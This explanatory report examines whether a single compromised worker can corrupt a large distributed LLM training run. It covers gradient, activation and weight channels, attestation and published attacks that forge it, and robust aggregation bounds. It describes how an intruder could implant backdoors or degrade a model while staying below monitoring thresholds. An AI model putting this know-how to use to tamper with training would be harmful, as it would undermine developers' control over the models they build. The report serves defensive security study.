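# Can one malicious worker corrupt a distributed training run?

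## How thousands of processors train one model, and where a corrupt one could act

A large language model predicts the next fragment of a text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, developers run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this for about a million steps. No single chip has enough memory or speed for this, so developers spread the work over thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which pool their results at every step.

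Because of this pooling, each processor's output feeds into the next calculation of all the others. If one processor sends wrong numbers, because of a defect or because an intruder controls it, the errors can spread to the whole model. How much harm one compromised machine could do, and whether the developer would notice, depends first on what that machine computes and which other machines rely on it. Below, a worker is one training process on one accelerator, and a node is a server that holds several workers, often eight.

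### One training step

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training on GPU clusters, divides a training step on a single GPU into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step. When many copies of the model train together, their gradients are averaged and usually clipped before the optimization step.

In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers one after another. The text is represented as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights and passes on a block of numbers called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures the model's error as the average, over all tokens in the batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

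The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule to calculate how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these results, with one number per parameter. Each layer also calculates activation gradients, which measure how the loss depends on the activations it received. It sends these to the layer before it, which needs them to calculate its own part of the gradient.

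Then comes averaging. If 128 copies of the model have each processed different text, the gradient that counts is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₂₈) / 128.

Clipping caps the size of this average at a limit c that developers choose. The size, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. If ‖g‖ exceeds c, the software multiplies every entry by c/‖g‖. A gradient four times the limit shrinks to a quarter of its length and keeps its direction. This protects a run against a batch that produces an unusually large gradient, but not against a gradient of ordinary size that points the wrong way.

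Finally the optimizer turns the gradient into new weights. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, with an optimizer named AdamW, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square. Apart from small correction terms, it changes a weight w as follows:

w ← w − η (m/√v + λw).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is a small constant that pulls weights towards zero. The running averages make up the optimizer state. They depend on recent gradients, so one bad gradient can keep affecting later updates.

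### Splitting one model over 16,384 processors

For a model of 405 billion parameters, *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* counts at least 6,480 gigabytes of memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. The GPUs that Meta used have 80 gigabytes each, so this data would fill 81 GPUs, leaving no room for activations. Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across workers. Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers into stages held by different workers. Workers that together hold one full copy of the model form a replica, and the piece each worker holds is its shard. Data parallelism runs many replicas side by side on different text and averages their gradients.

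The Llama 3 405B run is a useful example because Meta published its layout in detail. Meta arranged 16,384 GPUs as 8 × 16 × 128 for the main phase of training. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) explains the choice and lists what the workers exchange.

| Form of parallelism | Size | What one part holds | What workers exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
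| Tensor | 8 | a slice of each matrix in its layers | activations and their gradients | four times per layer |
| Pipeline | 16 | about 8 of the 126 layers | activations forwards, activation gradients backwards | at every stage boundary |
| Data | 128 | a full replica with its own text | gradients and updated weights | once per training step |

Each replica therefore consists of 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, and there are 128 replicas, so a single worker is 1/128 of one replica. Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each, and Meta kept each tensor group of eight inside one server to use the fast links there. A replica therefore occupies 16 servers, the run occupies 2,048, and a single server holds complete layers of the model.

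Meta interleaved those layers with the other servers' layers, so a server computes one layer, passes the activations on, and handles the same text again 16 layers later. Every sequence in a replica passes through each of its servers about eight times in the forward pass and about eight more in the backward pass.

The run dates from 2024 and is no longer large. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a system six times the size (HSDP is a variant of data parallelism). Some recent runs are smaller, though. The AI company Poolside used the same three forms of parallelism to train its Laguna M.1 model, which has 225.8 billion parameters, on 6,144 GPUs, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

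### Where a worker's output enters the run

Research on malicious workers began with a simpler setup. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) describe a central server that sends out the weights, collects a gradient from every worker and averages the gradients. They prove that a plain average does not tolerate even one Byzantine worker, meaning one that may send arbitrary values. A worker in this setup can do harm only by sending a bad gradient, which is also possible in the Llama 3 layout. There, each replica's gradient makes up 1/128 of the average, so an error in it shrinks to 1/128 of its size, though the sender can enlarge it beforehand to compensate.

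Large runs have no central server, however. Workers sum their gradients among themselves in an operation called all-reduce. In its common ring form, each worker receives a running total from one neighbour, adds its own numbers and forwards the result to the next. A corrupt worker can therefore alter the partial sum it forwards as well as its own contribution. An error added to the sum has the same effect wherever it enters, but a check that each worker calculated its own gradient correctly would miss tampering with the partial sum. No machine in the ring ever holds all the individual gradients, so none can compare them.

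A corrupt worker could also act through activations, which the central-server picture leaves out. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts workers that hold a full model and send only gradients with pipeline workers, which send activations and activation gradients straight into other workers' calculations. An error from an early stage can grow as it passes through later layers, and may cross an alarm threshold only several stages later, where the monitoring system blames an honest worker.

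In the Llama 3 layout, a server holds only about a sixteenth of the layers, but it can corrupt the gradient for all 405 billion parameters. If it corrupts the activations, every later layer in its replica works from bad input, the loss comes out wrong, and the backward pass carries the error through every layer. That replica's gradient still has a weight of only 1/128 in the average.

That dilution was weaker in the last part of the run, when Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens. Meta added context parallelism, which splits a long sequence among workers, and went from 128 data-parallel groups to 8, each with 2,048 GPUs. Workers in a group have to exchange intermediate results from the attention calculation, which relates each token to those before it, so a single corrupt node could affect up to 1/8 of the batch instead of 1/128.

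The last channel is the weights and optimizer state, where a corrupt worker's influence is least diluted. To save memory, Meta divided the optimizer state among the replicas instead of storing a full copy in each. At the end of a step, each worker receives the finished average for 1/128 of its shard, updates those weights, and sends the new values to its 127 counterparts in the other replicas. That makes each worker solely responsible for updating about 25 million parameters, and each node for about 200 million, or 0.05% of the model. Averaging and clipping have already happened by then, so neither limits the values a corrupt worker sends, and all the replicas use those values in the next step.

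Other runs make this design choice differently. At Poolside, some replicas repeat one another's updates in full, so the company can compare their weights. Within a replica, though, one worker calculates the central part of the update for an entire weight matrix and sends the pieces back to the others.

A run also reloads its stored weights whenever it restarts. Poolside loads the saved copy into a single replica, which broadcasts it to the others. Restarts are routine at this scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day.

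### The attacker

Suppose an attacker takes control of one node after it has joined the run. Attestation provides a signed report, rooted in hardware, of the firmware and software that a machine loaded. That report can show how the node started, but not that it was compromised later. An attacker who controls a node normally controls all its workers, so "one malicious worker" in practice means eight in the Llama 3 layout. Tensor parallelism gives little protection there, because the eight workers that could check one another's slices are all in the same server.

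The attacker can read whatever the node holds and change any number that it sends. They can't reach the rest of the cluster, the training code on other machines or the source of the training data. They also can't reach most of the model, since a Llama 3 server holds only about a sixteenth of the weights. The attacker doesn't choose the node's place in the pipeline either. Of the 16 servers in a replica, one turns the tokens into activations, one calculates the loss, and the other 14 work only on activations, so an attacker who compromises a random server has a seven in eight chance of getting one of those middle positions. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) study an attacker in such a position in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* and point out that it rules out the usual method of poisoning the training data.

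The attacker wants either to degrade the model or to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, draws a similar distinction between availability breakdown, which disrupts a system for its users, and integrity violation, which makes it produce what the adversary wants. NIST also notes that a backdoor requires control both during training and later, when the attacker must get the trigger into the model's input. The later step is easy with a public chatbot, since anyone can type to it.

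An attack counts as undetected here if it passes both the monitoring during training and the evaluations the developer runs before release. Monitoring covers the loss curve, the gradient's size and any comparisons the developer makes between machines. Evaluations test the finished model's abilities and safety.

These conditions affect the two goals differently. Degradation that passes the evaluations has to be small on everything they measure, so the attacker can only cause slight losses, damage an ability that nobody tests, or make the run take longer to reach the same quality. A backdoor is easier to hide from evaluations, because a model that behaves normally without the trigger will pass any test that does not contain it. The difficulty is planting the behaviour from one node. Crashing the run is easy but achieves neither goal, because the operators notice at once and replace the machine.

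### Malice and accident

Faulty hardware can also produce wrong results without an attacker. When it does so without raising an error, this is called silent data corruption. It accounted for 6 of the 419 unplanned interruptions in the 54 days that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers. Google estimated one such event every week or two for its Gemini models, as cited in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

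Accidental faults and deliberate attacks are studied together because the receiving machines cannot distinguish a wrong gradient produced by a worn circuit from one produced by an intruder. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) lists software bugs, hardware defects, lost messages and hacked machines as sources of the same Byzantine behaviour, and a defence that holds against arbitrary values holds against all of them. Accidents also supply a steady stream of cases on real clusters, which attacks do not.

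Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each of them and on a paired healthy node. The errors in the gradient were small, at worst about 5% of the true gradient's size, and the pretraining loss stayed close to normal. But the weights drifted away from those on the healthy node, and on some faulty nodes the loss spiked during later fine-tuning. The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large errors fade as training goes on, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise found that faults may look like harmless numerical noise or may make the weights diverge lastingly.

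If a broken machine can go unnoticed for a while, a careful intruder on the same machine presumably can too. Poolside traced abnormally large gradients in one run to a single machine with faulty arithmetic, and found that the machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. But a monitoring system that catches every defective GPU could still miss an intruder, because hardware faults are not deliberately directed or adjusted to avoid detection. An intruder may know the alarm thresholds and stay below them, can push the model in the same direction at every step, and can stop when someone starts looking.

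## What attestation proves about a training worker

Monitoring may miss a careful intruder, so a developer also has to keep intruders off the machines. The main tool for this is attestation, a check that a server must pass before it joins the run.

### From power-on to admission

The sequence begins with measured boot. When a server starts, code built into the hardware calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. That firmware then measures the next piece of software in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. A security chip keeps a running value R, and each new measurement m updates it:

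R ← H(R, m)

Here H(R, m) is the hash of R and m joined together. Software can add measurements to R but can't reset it without a restart, so malicious code that loads late in the sequence can't remove its own measurement from R.

Servers with confidential computing take a second measurement. They run the training software in a trusted execution environment, which on current servers is usually a virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory and shields it from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. In both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, a protected part of the system records the virtual machine's initial contents as a launch measurement.

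The protection also has to cover the GPUs, which do most of the calculation. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the hardware in NVIDIA's H100 blocks outside access to the GPU's memory and configuration registers and encrypts its traffic with the protected virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing for the later Blackwell and Rubin generations too. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends it across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. A run the size of Llama 3's would fill 228 such racks, and the gradients sent over the network between them would still need protection.

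The developer's verification software then requests a signed report by sending the server a new random number. The security processor signs the measurements together with this number, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. Because the number is new, a compromised server can't answer with a report it saved earlier.

The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA supplies these for the GPU. *NVIDIA Attestation* lists a service that checks reports remotely, one that supplies manifests of the expected measurements, and one that shows whether a certificate is still valid. The developer has to supply the reference values for the training software, because only the developer knows what the image (the packaged software that the virtual machine loads) should contain.

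If everything matches, a key server releases the secrets the node needs, such as the keys that decrypt the stored weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account, contrasts this with normal practice in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters. There, the key server relies on an identity that the cluster's own control software confirms, so an attacker who controls that software could obtain the secrets. With attestation, the key server relies on the signed report instead. A node without the keys can't join the job because it can't read the weights or take part in encrypted exchanges with other workers.

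At this point the developer has good evidence that genuine hardware had loaded approved software when it signed the report, but none of the steps has checked a gradient.

### Seven causes of a bad gradient

A worker can send a wrong gradient for many reasons, and attestation at start-up deals with only a few of them.

| Cause | Ruled out at start-up? | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Yes | The verifier must also reject genuine versions with known flaws |
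| Altered training code | Yes, if measured | Code that loads later needs its own check |
| Flaw exploited after boot | No | The measurements describe the start |
| Poisoned input data | No | A hash identifies data but can't show that it is clean |
| Faulty arithmetic | No | A defective chip can run genuine firmware |
| Physical tampering with memory | No | Intel and AMD exclude it from their guarantees |
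| Malicious image approved by an insider | No | The image matches its reference value |

The verifier also has to be strict about firmware versions. Researchers found a flaw that let a server's administrator undermine SEV-SNP. AMD fixed it and, in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), listed the minimum version values that a verifier can require for each processor family. A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD firmware would still admit a server with the flaw.

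The launch measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial contents. Training scripts, libraries and settings often load from disk later, so the developer has to link them to the measurement. Guo and colleagues do this with a Merkle tree, which hashes every block of a disk, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until a single value represents the whole disk. If an attacker changes one block, the check against that value fails. In their tests, this check cut sequential read speed by 62%.

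When an intruder takes over a node that has already joined the run, the most relevant cause is a flaw exploited after boot. Confidential computing makes that takeover harder. Anyone with administrator rights on an ordinary server can change the numbers a worker sends, but on a protected server the intruder needs a flaw inside the virtual machine, such as a bug in a library that handles incoming data, or a flaw in the isolation itself. The attestation report from start-up still looks valid after the intruder gets in, though.

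A worker training on poisoned data computes the correct gradient for harmful text. A hash can show that the worker used the approved dataset, but someone may have poisoned that dataset before the developer approved it.

The measurements don't reveal faulty arithmetic either. The defective nodes on which Ma and colleagues trained their models would presumably have passed attestation, since a worn circuit doesn't alter the firmware or the software. A GPU would presumably also pass if an attacker forced bit flips in its memory.

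An insider who gets a malicious image approved can do more damage than a single corrupt worker. The verifier accepts any image on its list of reference values, so every node that runs the malicious image passes. The signed reports record which image each node ran, which would help a later investigation. To prevent the attack, the developer has to control changes to the list, for example by requiring a second person to review each one.

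### The gap between measurement and use

An attestation report describes a machine at one moment, but a training run lasts weeks or months. Guo and colleagues raise this problem about earlier systems that ran shared training inside protected environments. A single report at deployment shows that training started from a known state, but it can't show whether a participant skips part of the agreed procedure in a later round.

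Developers can narrow the gap by requesting new reports during the run. Guo and colleagues measured 3 milliseconds for a report from a virtual security chip and less than 7 for one from AMD's security processor, so a developer could request one at every training step. The information in the report limits this method.

A new report would show whether a server had restarted with different software, and whether its firmware meets a minimum version that the manufacturer raised after the run began. If the operating system adds a measurement to R for every program it loads, the report would also reveal an unexpected program. But an intruder who takes over a running program through a bug, and loads nothing new, changes neither R nor the launch measurement, which always describes the virtual machine's initial contents.

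Restarting nodes from the approved image removes an intruder who exists only in memory, which new reports alone do not do. The frequent interruptions of the Llama 3 run would have given many chances for such restarts. However, the intruder may return through the same flaw.

### Attesting the computation itself

Some researchers have tried to attest training while it happens. Their work is on federated learning, in which separate organisations or devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server.

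*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system unrelated to the pipeline monitor of the same name. Sentinel adds code to the training program so that a recorder in a trusted execution environment can log the program's execution path and its use of critical variables, including the data, weights, gradients and loss. After each round, the environment signs the log together with the update and a fresh random number from the server. The server accepts the update only if the log matches the expected course of training. For example, gradients must come from the backward pass, and only the optimizer may change the weights.

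The Sentinel experiments simulated 100 clients training small image classifiers, and attacked the training by diverting the program to a malicious optimizer or by replacing honest updates. When the server simply averaged the updates, backdoor success rates ranged from 8% to 71%. With Sentinel, they were 0% in every test. The design nearly guarantees this result, because both attacks break rules that the recorder enforces. A client that trained correctly on already poisoned data would probably pass Sentinel's checks.

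Sentinel lengthened training by 9% to 20% on Raspberry Pi computers, and the server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to verify a report. The design assumes that the inserted code, the privileged software that protects it and the hardware are all sound, and it does not defend directly against physical attacks. A comparable recorder for the GPU servers in a training cluster would have to cover the programs that run on the GPUs, whereas Sentinel's recorder follows a program on a small processor.

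VerifiableFL attests inputs and outputs instead of the program's execution path. Each task, such as local training or averaging, runs in an environment that protects the integrity of its code and data but holds no secrets. After the task, a security processor signs a record containing hashes of the input, the code and the output. An auditor then joins the records into a graph, in which the output hash of one task must equal the input hash of the next. The auditor can detect an update altered in transit because the hashes differ, and a skipped task because the graph has the wrong structure.

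In a large run, such records could reveal tampering with a partial sum during an all-reduce, but workers would have to record every partial sum they received and forwarded.

Guo and colleagues tested VerifiableFL with four clients. With one H100 GPU per client, GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, trained less than 10% slower than it did without protection. Running the same job in protected virtual machines without the detailed records slowed it by less than 4%. LeNet, a tiny image classifier, trained 29% slower because its clients did little computing between exchanges, so the fixed overhead took up a larger share of the training time.

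The LeNet result suggests that hashing could slow frontier training, where workers exchange data far more often than the GPT-2 clients, which computed for about 14 minutes per round. In the Llama 3 layout, each worker holds about 3.2 billion parameters, so its gradient takes up roughly 12.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Guo and colleagues needed 0.69 seconds to hash one gigabyte. At that speed, hashing each gradient would take almost nine seconds, while a run that completes a million steps in three months spends less than eight seconds on each step. Hashing in parallel would cut the time, but the records would also have to cover the weights and activations that workers exchange.

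The team signed the prototype's records with a virtual security chip because the hardware the design needs doesn't exist yet. The design requires a small change to AMD's security firmware, and AMD does not let outsiders load modified versions.

Even complete records would not rule out every cause of a bad result. Each record shows that the specified code turned a given input into a given output at least once. If the GPU multiplies wrongly, the security processor signs a record of the wrong result, and only replay on another machine would reveal the error. If an attacker exploits a bug in the approved code, the code's hash still matches. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a form of replay, calls hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary", mainly because it depends on the hardware's isolation.

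### Attacks on attestation itself

Researchers broke that isolation several times in 2025 and 2026. Some attacks require physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and observed the encrypted traffic. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so identical data produces identical ciphertext, and these repetitions revealed secrets. From a fully updated Intel server, the team extracted a key that attestation relies on and could then sign reports for software that ran without protection.

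They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU work outside any protected environment. They only needed to forge the CPU's report and did not break the GPU's own security.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues went from reading memory to changing its contents. Their device, which costs $159 in parts, drops selected writes to memory, so the processor goes on using old data. The memory encryption doesn't detect this because it doesn't check whether data is current. Earlier active attacks of this kind worked only on the older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker must control the server's software and needs brief physical access once to install the device.

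DDRop demonstrates two attacks on Intel TDX. In the first, the attacker gives their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, and it passes attestation. In the second, the attacker switches another user's protected virtual machine into debug mode, copies its memory and restores the original state. The machine's attestation status stays the same, so periodic re-attestation would not detect the attack. A stricter memory setting in TDX blocks the debug attack but not the forged measurement.

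Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation for the same reason. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) provides fixes for another attack that needs physical access, although AMD considers that attack outside its threat model too. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure locations. That suits a developer with its own guarded data centre better than one that rents servers, but it does not remove the risk from technicians, contractors or tampering during delivery, which the DDRop team lists as routes for an attack.

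Other attacks need only control of the hypervisor, which an intruder with administrator rights on the server may have. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attacker. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) nevertheless describe attacks that forge attestation reports by manipulating the connections between components inside AMD processors. BreakFAST succeeded every time on two recent generations of AMD servers. AMD accepted BreakFAST as in scope and had already released firmware fixes for Fabricked. A developer that requires the fixed versions can keep out servers with known flaws, but new flaws keep appearing. *Mior* (2026), published less than five months after AMD's bulletin on Fabricked, describes another forgery through the same internal connections.

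Attestation at start-up offers even less protection against an attack on a virtual machine that is already running. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious hypervisor could corrupt the stack pointer, which marks where a running program keeps its working data. AMD has released mitigations. Attacks that only read protected memory also matter. *SKYFALL*, for example, extracts data from AMD's protected virtual machines. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker who steals the key to a participant's encrypted connection can depart from the agreed training procedure despite the attestation.

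An attacker may not need to steal or forge anything if the verifier can't tell which machine it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation report to the encrypted connection that carries it. None prevented relay attacks, in which the verifier approves a genuine server but sends its data to a malicious one.

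All of the processor attacks targeted Intel or AMD hardware, so they do not show whether NVIDIA's Arm-based Vera CPU has similar weaknesses. Giersfeld and colleagues leave open whether a similar technique would work on Arm. Researchers have not fully studied Arm's security processors and internal connections for this kind of flaw.

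## Mathematical results: averaging, robust aggregation and their limits

Attestation can't show whether a worker's gradient is honest, so a developer has to examine the gradient itself. Researchers have studied how to combine n gradients when up to f of them may be arbitrary. Most of their theorems assume that a trusted central server sees every gradient. In the Llama 3 layout, n is the number of replicas, 128. A corrupt node counts as one bad gradient (f = 1), because its eight workers all belong to the same replica.

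### Why averaging fails against one bad worker

Averaging is a linear rule, which means that the server multiplies each gradient by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

In a plain average, every weight λ is 1/n. The proof from Blanchard and colleagues that a plain average can't tolerate even one Byzantine worker covers every linear rule with non-zero weights, and it is short. Suppose the attacker controls worker n and wants the result to be some vector U. The attacker sends

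Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server adds up the weighted gradients, the honest gradients cancel and only U, the vector the malicious worker chose, remains. The server could prevent this by setting that worker's weight, λₙ, to zero, but it would have to know which worker is malicious.

If four honest workers send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for a single parameter, their mean is 1.0. A malicious fifth worker can make the mean of all five −1.0 by sending 5 × (−1.0) − 4.0 = −9. The optimizer then moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The median of the five values is still 1.0.

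The proof assumes the attacker knows all the honest gradients. Without that knowledge, an attacker can still send a gradient so large that it outweighs all the others, and clipping the average afterwards does not correct its direction. A simple check of each gradient's size would catch this attack, because the attacker has to send a gradient about 255 times as long as an honest one to reverse the average of 128 similar gradients. In a ring all-reduce, however, each server would have to check its own gradient before the summing starts, so the attacker would control the check on the corrupt server.

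### Rules that replace the average

Robust aggregation rules are non-linear. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole gradients. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, which combines both approaches. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposed centered clipping. In the table, xᵢ is the gradient from worker i and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

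| Rule | What the server computes | Proven limit | Most bad replicas out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | for each parameter, the median of the n values | f < n/2 | 63 |
| Trimmed mean | for each parameter, the mean after dropping the f largest and f smallest values | f < n/2 | 63 |
| Geometric median | the vector v that minimises Σ‖v − xᵢ‖ | f < n/2 | 63 |
| Krum | the xᵢ with the smallest sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | 2f + 2 < n | 62 |
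| Bulyan | n − 2f gradients chosen one by one with Krum, then for each parameter the mean of the n − 4f values nearest the median | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 31 |
| Centered clipping | v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖) | f ≤ n/10 | 12 |

With the five values above and f = 1, Krum adds up each value's squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Each 1.0 scores 0.01, the values 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −9 scores about 198, so Krum picks 1.0. The trimmed mean drops −9 and 1.1 and returns 0.97. Centered clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the previous step's result, and limits how far each worker's value can be from v before averaging. If v is 1.0 and the limit τ is 0.2, the bad worker's distance from v is cut from 10 to 0.2, and the result is 0.96. Bulyan needs at least seven workers to tolerate one bad one.

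Krum scores each gradient by its distance to only its nearest neighbours, to guard against collusion. A rule that picks the gradient closest to all the others can withstand one malicious worker. With two or more, some can send extreme values that shift the centre of the gradients, while another sends a gradient at the new centre, which the rule then picks.

One bad replica in 128 is far below every limit in the table. In the last part of the Llama 3 run, Meta trained with only eight data-parallel groups, so one bad group would have been 12.5% of the total. That is within the limits for Krum and Bulyan but above the 10% for which Karimireddy and colleagues proved their result.

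### How much error one worker can still cause

To stay below these limits is not enough, because a rule can keep the attacker from taking over and still return a poor estimate. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, offer a definition that measures the quality of the estimate. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every subset S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average over i in S of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

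where x̄ is the mean of S. The subset S stands for the honest workers, whoever they are. The left side is the squared error of the result. The average on the right is the variance of the honest gradients, and its square root is their spread. A small κ means that the bad workers can move the result by only a small part of the honest spread.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), because the server cannot always tell a malicious worker from an honest one with unusual data. Suppose 127 workers send 0 for some parameter and one sends 1. If the worker that sent 1 is malicious, the honest workers agree perfectly, and the rule has to return exactly 0. If that worker is honest and one of the others is malicious, the honest mean is 1/127. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so the rule must return 0 in both, and its error in the second case is 1/127,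 about 9% of the honest spread.

For one bad worker in 128, the bound gives κ ≥ 1/126. For one in 1,000, it gives κ ≥ 1/998, or an error of about 3% of the spread. A single worker therefore has less influence in a larger run, if the developer uses a good rule. Of the rules that Allouah and colleagues analysed, only the trimmed mean matches the order of the bound. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, κ stays near 1 or above, apart from numerical constants, however many honest workers there are, so their guarantee is hardly better than that of a single honest worker's gradient.

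The team's remedy, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, including itself, before the server applies one of the usual rules. With one bad worker in 128, each gradient becomes the average of all the gradients except the one farthest from it. This lowers κ to the order of f/n for the weaker rules too.

These are worst-case figures, and the lone worker does less damage if the gradients behave well. Yin and colleagues assume that the values for each parameter are not too skewed. For a bowl-shaped loss, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is then proportional to

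α + 1/√n

where α = f/n is the share of bad workers. (Yin and colleagues write m for the number of workers.) The factor in front, left out here, is the noise in one worker's gradient. With one bad worker in 128, α is 0.8%, while 1/√n, the random error that remains after averaging, is 8.8%. So the attacker adds about a tenth of the noise that is there anyway. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) attributes this good result to the assumption about skewness. Without it, the error depends on the square root of α, which is also 8.8%.

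An attacker can therefore cause an error of 1% or 9% of the spread, depending on how often honest workers send extreme values. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that extreme values are common in deep learning, and they warn about language tasks in particular.

The proven bounds are also loose. Centered clipping is guaranteed a squared error of at most 4,000 δρ², where δ is the share of bad workers and ρ is the typical distance between two honest gradients. For one bad worker in 128, the bound is about 31ρ², which is worse than the guarantee for using one honest gradient picked at random. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, and the rule did much better in their experiments. The theorem shows how the error grows with δ, but its bound is too loose for a developer to use at this scale.

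### Many parameters and unlike data

The guarantees also weaken as the number of parameters, d, grows. If an attacker shifts each parameter's gradient by a small amount s, the whole gradient moves by s√d. For Llama 3 405B, √d is about 636,000. Honest gradients differ from one another by similar distances for the same reason, so a shift that looks normal for each parameter also looks normal overall. But the honest deviations are random and largely cancel in the average, while the attacker can choose the direction of all 405 billion shifts.

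*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* showed that the deviation an attacker can get past the earlier rules grows at least with √d, and that a single bad worker can make those rules produce useless models. An attacker can also concentrate the whole permitted deviation in a few parameters. Bulyan's second stage blocks this by discarding extreme values for each parameter separately.

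Krum's proof contains the same factor. It holds only if the true gradient is longer than η√d·σ, where σ is the noise per parameter and η depends on n and f. For one bad worker in 128, η is about 16, so the length of the noise in a replica's gradient must be less than a sixteenth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, and *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that the condition must eventually fail.

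The median and the trimmed mean have the same problem. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees*, their error can reach the order of σ√(αd) when σ limits the noise in any single direction, compared with an optimal σ√α. The trimmed mean can still have a good κ because Allouah and colleagues measure error against the total spread, which can itself be √d times the spread in any one direction. Some methods reach the optimum, but Karimireddy and colleagues describe earlier ones as needing computation that grows with d², which is infeasible for billions of parameters.

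*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proved that no rule that returns one worker's gradient unchanged, as Krum does, is safe when different workers have errors in different parameters. If each of the 128 replicas contained one faulty machine, every replica's gradient would be partly wrong, and Krum would have to return one of them. The median would still work as long as most values for each parameter were correct. Scattered hardware faults could create this situation, but one compromised node would not.

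Robust rules also do harm when no attacker is present. The median differs from the mean whenever the values are lopsided. Karimireddy and colleagues give a distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 16 machines, none of them malicious, with half of the examples from one class and a quarter from another. The median-type rules reached only 75% accuracy because they ignored the eight rarer classes. The trimmed mean and centered clipping were not limited in this way. Each machine used one example per step, which makes gradients differ as much as possible, so a large run would presumably suffer less. For a language model, the equivalent loss would be in rare languages or subjects.

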